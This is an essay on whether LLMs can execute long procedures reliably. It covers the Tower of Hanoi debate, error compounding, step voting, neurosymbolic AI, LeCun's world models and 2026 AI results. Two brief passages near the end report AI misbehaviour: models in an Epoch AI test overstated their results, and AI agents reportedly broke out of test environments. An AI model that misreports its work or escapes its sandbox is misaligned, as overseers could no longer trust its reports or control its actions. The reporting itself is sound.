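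But Razied blamed training by pure imitation, not autoregressive generation, and developers no longer rely on imitation alone. They also train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its own attempts reach the right result. Some of those attempts include mistakes, so the model is rewarded for recovering from them. This makes Razied's defence weaker for reasoning models than it was for the chatbots of 2023.

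Apple's data include cases where models recovered from errors. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models tended to try wrong solutions first and reach the correct one later in their thinking. On the largest puzzles, they often settled on an early wrong solution and stayed with it. Reasoning models also did better than ordinary ones on the medium-sized puzzles, even though they wrote far more. If every extra token brought another chance of permanent failure, they should have done worse.

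Miranda suggests replacing the formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track. At each step, a system on track goes wrong with probability e, and a system off track recovers with probability r. After many steps, the chance of being on track settles at:

r / (e + r)

With e at 1% and r at 20%, this is about 95%, however long the text becomes. With r at zero, it reduces to LeCun's formula. Miranda proposes this as a hypothesis to test, particularly for systems in which a separate program checks each step, and reports no results. The hypothesis suits a chain of reasoning that only has to end with the right answer, but not the final list of moves in Apple's experiment, where a correction on the next line could not make up for an illegal move.

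Some critics add that a question usually has many acceptable answers. In the discussion under *Contra LeCun*, a defender of the argument proves that if a model's predictions differ at all from the patterns of human text, its outputs become exponentially less probable as human text as they get longer. The post's author replies that we want text that makes sense, not text that a particular person would have written. That is right, but LeCun's version already allows for it, because e is the chance of leaving the whole set of correct answers.

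Under this definition, an answer that makes a slip and then corrects it may still count as correct. If e counts every slip, the formula wrongly treats the repaired ones as fatal. The formula is much safer if e counts only the slips that a model never repairs, but then we cannot find e by counting mistakes, and it may be very small. LeCun's slides give no measurement of it. Later theory has the same problem. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), for example, assumes, in analysing long outputs, that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

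### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An early error may also make a model more likely to get later steps wrong, even when those steps do not depend on it. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a wrong partial result cannot explain an error in it. For example, any number ending in 7 times any number ending in 8 ends in 6. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) found that LLMs struggled with this digit when they wrote out the whole product, and did better when the prompt supplied the correct earlier digits. The paper suggests that a model may follow wrong digits with more wrong digits because it is trained to continue text in a way that resembles what came before.

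In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues studied this effect in longer tasks. They gave models the plan and the necessary facts, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step fell as the tasks went on, and models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their own earlier mistakes. Making the models larger did not eliminate this problem, but letting them reason before answering reduced it.

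*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes the effect with an equation in which the failure rate at each step is a baseline rate plus a constant c times the sum of all earlier failure rates. The rate therefore grows by a factor of 1 + c at every step. If it starts at 1% and c is 0.02, it passes 7% by step 100. The paper offers this as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

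This effect, in which earlier mistakes cause later ones, cannot by itself explain the sudden collapse at eight discs, because in Apple's test the first illegal move already meant failure. The effect could still matter if errors in the model's thinking made errors in its final list of moves more likely.

Sinha and colleagues also draw a more hopeful conclusion from the way errors compound. If a model gets 99% of steps right, LeCun's formula gives it an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, the number rises to about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times longer. LeCun uses the formula to argue that errors eventually become all but inevitable, but it can also be used to calculate how accurate a model must be at each step to complete a task of a fixed length.

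### A million moves without an error

For a tower of twenty discs, that standard is one error in 1.5 million moves. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the puzzle without a wrong move by correcting errors along the way. They split the task into individual moves and gave each one to several fresh LLM calls, along with the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next. The calls voted on each move, and the system accepted an answer once it led by a set number of votes. The system also discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, which suggested an error.

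Requiring a slightly larger lead in the vote can overcome the compounding of errors. Suppose that each call is wrong 1% of the time, always with the same wrong move, and that the calls err independently. Each vote then favours the right move by 99 to 1, and if the winner needs a lead of k votes, the odds that the right move wins are 99^k to 1. With a lead of three, the system makes a mistake about once in 970,000 moves and has roughly a one in three chance of finishing the tower. With a lead of four, it makes a mistake about once in 96 million moves and finishes 99% of the time.

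Voting benefits from the independence between errors that LeCun's critics reject. If a model consistently produced the same wrong move in some position, most of its calls would return that move, and more voting would only confirm the mistake. Meyerson and colleagues succeeded because the model was usually right at every step, so none of the million moves was beyond it.

Whether Meyerson's result refutes LeCun depends on which of his claims we mean. The result doesn't contradict his formula for one long answer that nobody checks, and voting at every step makes sense only if uncorrected errors would otherwise accumulate. LeCun could also call the voting system a major redesign. In the conversation with Manyika, he says that systems in which an LLM proposes many candidates and a separate network picks the best are "no longer pure LLMs". Meyerson's system has no such network, but an ordinary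 program tracks the position and counts the votes.

However, the result contradicts LeCun's 2023 statement that a solution would require LLMs to stop being autoregressive. Every call in Meyerson's system still wrote one token at a time. The researchers made a million-step procedure reliable by changing how they combined the calls, without a new kind of model. The method depends on dividing a task into short steps whose answers are easy to compare, and for the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers supplied both the division and the rule to follow. It would be much harder to apply to a task such as writing a legal argument, where two good answers may have no sentence in common and people may not know the right steps beforehand.

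## What each side concludes about AGI

Marcus does not excuse LLMs for failing to solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, even though many people can't solve it either, because he wants AGI to combine "human adaptiveness with computational brute force and reliability". People built calculators because they make mistakes in arithmetic, and he doesn't want an AGI that makes the same mistakes, such as failing to carry the one. He adds that people often fail because they lack memory, whereas an LLM has gigabytes of it.

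The point about memory is weaker than it sounds, because those gigabytes mostly hold the model's weights, which stay fixed while it works. The model can keep track of the discs only through the text in its context and the temporary calculations it makes from that text. Still, the Claude and DeepSeek models in Apple's test could write up to 64,000 tokens, and a patient person with enough paper to write that much could solve the puzzle with eight discs.

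Chan answered Marcus's definition in two ways. First, Chan argued that an LLM can already solve these puzzles if it has a simple code interpreter, a tool that runs the programs the model writes. Ordinary chatbots come with such tools, so Chan saw no reason to judge the model without them. Second, Chan was willing to accept Marcus's use of the term AGI. If AGI must multiply 13-digit numbers without error, then people lack it, but they have another kind of general intelligence. It lets researchers find new ideas, salespeople persuade customers, and someone notice that a script would do a job better and write one. Chan wanted to know whether LLMs could become superhuman in that sense.

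Marcus's definition describes a useful machine, but it makes reliable execution part of the meaning of AGI, so his third premise is true by definition. The definition also strengthens Chan's first reply, because if reliability is what counts, it should not matter whether the network or an attached program provides it.

LeCun objects to the word "general" in AGI. In the conversation with Manyika, he says that human intelligence is specialized, since a $30 gadget can beat most of us at chess. He prefers "human-level AI" for systems with all human capabilities, and has no doubt that machines will eventually reach that level. He uses "advanced machine intelligence" for what people and animals share, including an understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan. Failing a puzzle that people also find hard is weak evidence that a system lacks either kind of intelligence.

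### Whether running code counts as neurosymbolic AI

When critics pointed out that the models could solve Apple's puzzles by writing code, as in Lawsen's test with 15 discs, Marcus called this "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", because code is symbolic. He also compared the models to a student who uses software in a calculus exam, when the teacher already has the answer and wants to know whether the student understands the method.

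In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) extended the claim to the industry's leading products. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, had said that progress came from data and "not from people putting programs inside". Marcus replied that a code interpreter is exactly such a program. He cited results from xAI's Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test on which extra training brought diminishing gains and tools brought a large one. He also saw symbolic elements in the models' search through several solutions and in their training on data generated by symbolic rules.

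One objection is that this reduces Marcus's bold thesis about how minds work, that neural networks need built-in machinery for variables, to the weaker claim that LLMs do better with a computer. But he already favored a hybrid approach before Apple's paper, which partly answers the objection. In 2018 he described deep learning as "one tool among many" and proposed joining it to symbolic systems, and in 2022 he again called for both.

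Language models that write and run code are a different kind of hybrid from the one Marcus suggested in 2018, in which networks would handle perception and symbolic systems would handle inference and abstraction. When a model like o3 solves the Tower of Hanoi with code, the network determines that a program is needed, chooses the method and writes the program, and an interpreter runs it. The interpreter works with variables, as Marcus has demanded since the 1990s, but the network does much of the abstract work he had assigned to the symbolic system.

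The wider label also weakens Marcus's conclusion about AGI. If an LLM with an interpreter is neurosymbolic, AI companies are already building hybrids, and an argument against pure LLMs no longer applies to their products. He replies that adding an interpreter to an LLM is not enough. He calls neurosymbolic AI probably necessary but not sufficient, and thinks it may be a mistake to leave LLMs at the core. He also says that the network writing the code still depends on similarity to its training examples, so the code gets worse as problems become less familiar.

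That last argument is his best, because it says the generalization problem lies in finding a procedure rather than running one, and researchers can test it. They would have to ask models to write programs that solve new puzzles, not textbook ones like the Tower of Hanoi.

Marcus has held this position since. In the 2026 essay that discussed the Tufts robot study, he called Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code "genuinely impressive" but said it made plenty of mistakes and was "obviously not AGI". Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call neuro-symbolic AI a "broad church" and still the most promising path to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning. The category is hard to argue against because it is broad enough to include both a chatbot with Python and a robot with a purpose-built planner, but the success of one is little evidence for the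 other.

### LeCun's alternative

LeCun left Meta after 12 years and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs and a professor at New York University. He raised a reported $1 billion in seed funding for the company, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). AMI Labs is building world models, which predict how a situation will change, including in response to actions.

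The main idea is to predict a summary of what will happen and leave out the details. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token, because there are only so many tokens. Nobody can usefully do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), therefore has two networks that learn together. An encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, its representation. A predictor then estimates the representation of the next observation. For a system that takes actions, training tries to reduce:

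error = distance between predictor(encoder(now), action) and encoder(next)

Because the target is a representation, the encoder can drop unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. But it could also reduce the error to zero by giving the same output for every input, which would make the representation useless. LeCun calls this "collapse", and training has to prevent it by making the encoder keep as much information about the input as it can.

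A system with such a model can plan by trying out sequences of actions in the model and picking the one whose predicted outcome comes closest to the goal. LeCun says pure LLMs don't do this kind of search. Systems that use an LLM to generate many answers and select the best do a "very primitive" version of it, he says, but he thinks they search in the wrong place, among strings of tokens.

For the Tower of Hanoi, a good encoder would ignore the lighting and wood grain and keep only which peg each disc is on. The rules fix the order of the discs on a peg, so eight discs have 3^8 = 6,561 possible arrangements, and an ordinary search program can find the shortest solution almost instantly. But LeCun wants the system to learn a continuous representation, in which each prediction may be slightly off. Those errors could also compound over 255 moves.

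LeCun accepts that prediction gets harder further into the future. He proposes a hierarchy of models in which the higher levels keep less detail and predict further ahead. The puzzle has a natural hierarchy, since "move the top seven discs out of the way" can be a single step in a plan. But the system would still have to turn that step into 127 exact moves. LeCun gives Manyika no example of a JEPA system doing anything similar, so the failures of LLMs are not yet evidence that his design would do better.

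LeCun also argues that text is too small a source of knowledge. A Chinese news report from November 2026, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* ("LeCun: training on text alone will never bring AI to human-level intelligence") (杨, 2026), gives his calculation. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes. By age four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerves, which comes to 115 terabytes.

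The calculation is correct, but raw bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, and JEPA is based on the idea that a learner should discard much of the detail. The comparison supports the modest claim that text leaves out much about the physical world, and this missing information matters more for robots than for long multiplication.

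### Where LeCun and Marcus disagree

LeCun and Marcus agree that pure LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence and that AI needs better planning and models of the world. Marcus recalls, with some bitterness, that LeCun called his 2018 paper "mostly wrong" and later adopted almost the same points. His account is fair about LLMs, but it omits their disagreement about what to build instead. Marcus wants the world models to be symbolic, whereas LeCun wants networks to learn them and to search in a continuous space.

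According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (November 2025), LeCun has said that neurosymbolic approaches are "incompatible" with neural-network learning. One technical reason to think so is that back-propagation needs small changes in the weights to produce small changes in the output. A symbolic rule either applies or does not, so a small change in the weights usually has no effect on the output and gives the network nothing to learn from.

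Some researchers get around this by replacing true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so that small changes register. Others keep the symbolic program outside the network. For AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems, Google DeepMind trained a network on problems that a symbolic system had generated. "Incompatible" is therefore too strong for hybrids in general, but it is difficult to train a network and a set of strict rules together as one system.

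### The case for scaling

The optimists' case begins with size. In 2020 Hinton told the journalist Karen Hao, whose later book *Empire of AI* Marcus quotes, that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while GPT-3, then a very large model, had only 175 billion. Hinton expected deep learning "to be able to do everything" and blamed its flaws on limited data, computing power and network design. Nobody knows how many of a network's weights are equivalent to one brain connection, so the comparison shows that models had room to grow but doesn't show what they would be able to do if they grew.

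Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and another Turing Award winner, made a historical argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers have tried since the 1950s to build human insights into machines, and that general methods using more computing power have repeatedly outperformed these efforts. He told the journalist who wrote the Scientific American article that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". This is an argument against Marcus's remedy, but it does not imply that the general method has to be an LLM.

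Elon Musk bases his predictions of when AI will surpass people on the growth of computing power. Marcus (2026) recalls in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that in April 2024 Musk said AI hardware was growing roughly tenfold every nine months and software was improving too. Musk guessed then that AI would be smarter than any individual person by about the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that it would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more cautious, saying that a year earlier he had not expected a short path to superintelligence, but "Now I think it may happen."

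Marcus points out that Musk has moved the date back by two years, and says he twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet and got no response. A missed deadline is a good reason to distrust the next one, but it does not show that progress has stopped.

People can reject Marcus's claim of a fundamental limit without sharing this optimism. Chan noted in 2025 that the computing power used for training could not keep growing exponentially for long, and that developers might run out of data. Models also got worse over very long texts and made things up. Chan thought that if researchers could not solve such problems despite their best efforts, that would be a good reason to expect a dead end. It would be a better reason than Apple's puzzles, because these problems affect the work people want LLMs to do.

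### The record in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The solution proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, highlights the accompanying formal proof, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

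A month later, OpenAI released 722 papers that solve open problems, by Häggström's count in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (2026). In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture related to how prime numbers are distributed. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that this proof was also machine-verified, but that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

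In 2025 Marcus wrote that we would not "solve physics" with systems that could not manage the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. These proofs are in mathematics, not physics, but they undermine that inference. Either the newer models have learned to carry out long procedures, or research at this level does not require them to do so unaided. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the success, because the system can try again when Lean rejects a step, so a mistake takes time to fix but does not ruin the result. The models Apple tested had no such checker. The proofs therefore support Marcus's advice to use symbolic tools but count against his use of the puzzle to predict what LLM-based systems could achieve.

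In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system behind OpenAI's 722 papers "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data "with no generality whatsoever". He complained, reasonably, that OpenAI had not disclosed the procedure or the failure rate. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell which reading is right. But in July 2025 he had welcomed the use of symbolic tools and rule-generated data, the same ingredients, as a vindication. The two judgements are consistent only if we take seriously his statement that neurosymbolic AI is not sufficient for AGI.

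Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. He argued that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed the mathematician. This is a sound reason to deny that the result shows AGI, but the same argument would apply to many human collaborations in which neither partner could have succeeded alone.

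Another worry is that people have learned little from some of these proofs. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who found it "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the Navier–Stokes proof. This makes the proof less useful to mathematicians, but it can still be correct even if it is unreadable.

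The ARC-AGI-3 scores bear more directly on generalization. The test puts a system in small interactive environments whose rules it must work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Such a rise in eight months is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on unfamiliar problems. Developers may have trained on similar environments once the test was public, which is Marcus's usual reply. The gap between the two scores also gives Chan some support, since the setup around a model can matter a great deal.

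Results on open-ended work are much weaker. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. They still expect rapid progress, and think the pace of human and organizational change will matter more than capability.

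LeCun draws the line in nearly the same place. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that outside mathematics and software, current AI only replays knowledge that people have accumulated, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* ("Yann LeCun: AI ruling humanity is science fiction") (박, 2026). He had told Manyika that these two fields are exceptions because developers can run a program or check a proof automatically, while most other answers need a person to rate them. That explains the pattern well, but mathematics and software are a large exception to grant after calling autoregressive LLMs "doomed" on a 2024 slide.

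In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to such exceptions as a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics play down each achievement and promise to reconsider after the next one. This charge applies less to Marcus, because at the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, set ten challenges in advance. In early September 2026, six days before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution, Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero".

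### Risk and forecasts

LeCun and Marcus draw different conclusions about the danger from their shared doubts about LLMs. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that AI agents had recently broken out of their test environments because of poor design, and that these incidents were "totally preventable". Marcus thinks unreliable systems need outside control. At a conference in Dubai in December 2026, he called for an international regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* ("NYU professor predicts no artificial general intelligence in 2027").

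In the same talk, Marcus said that his "number one prediction" was that AGI would not arrive in 2027. The news agency defines AGI as AI that performs all cognitive tasks at a human level. Marcus also requires the reliability of a calculator, so his forecast could still be correct if a system matched people at every such task but made mistakes as often as they do. Musk's forecast for the same year covers only digital work. Even if it came true, it would not settle whether AI can understand the physical world, which is what LeCun cares about most. LeCun told Manyika that the field still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs", but gave no date for them.
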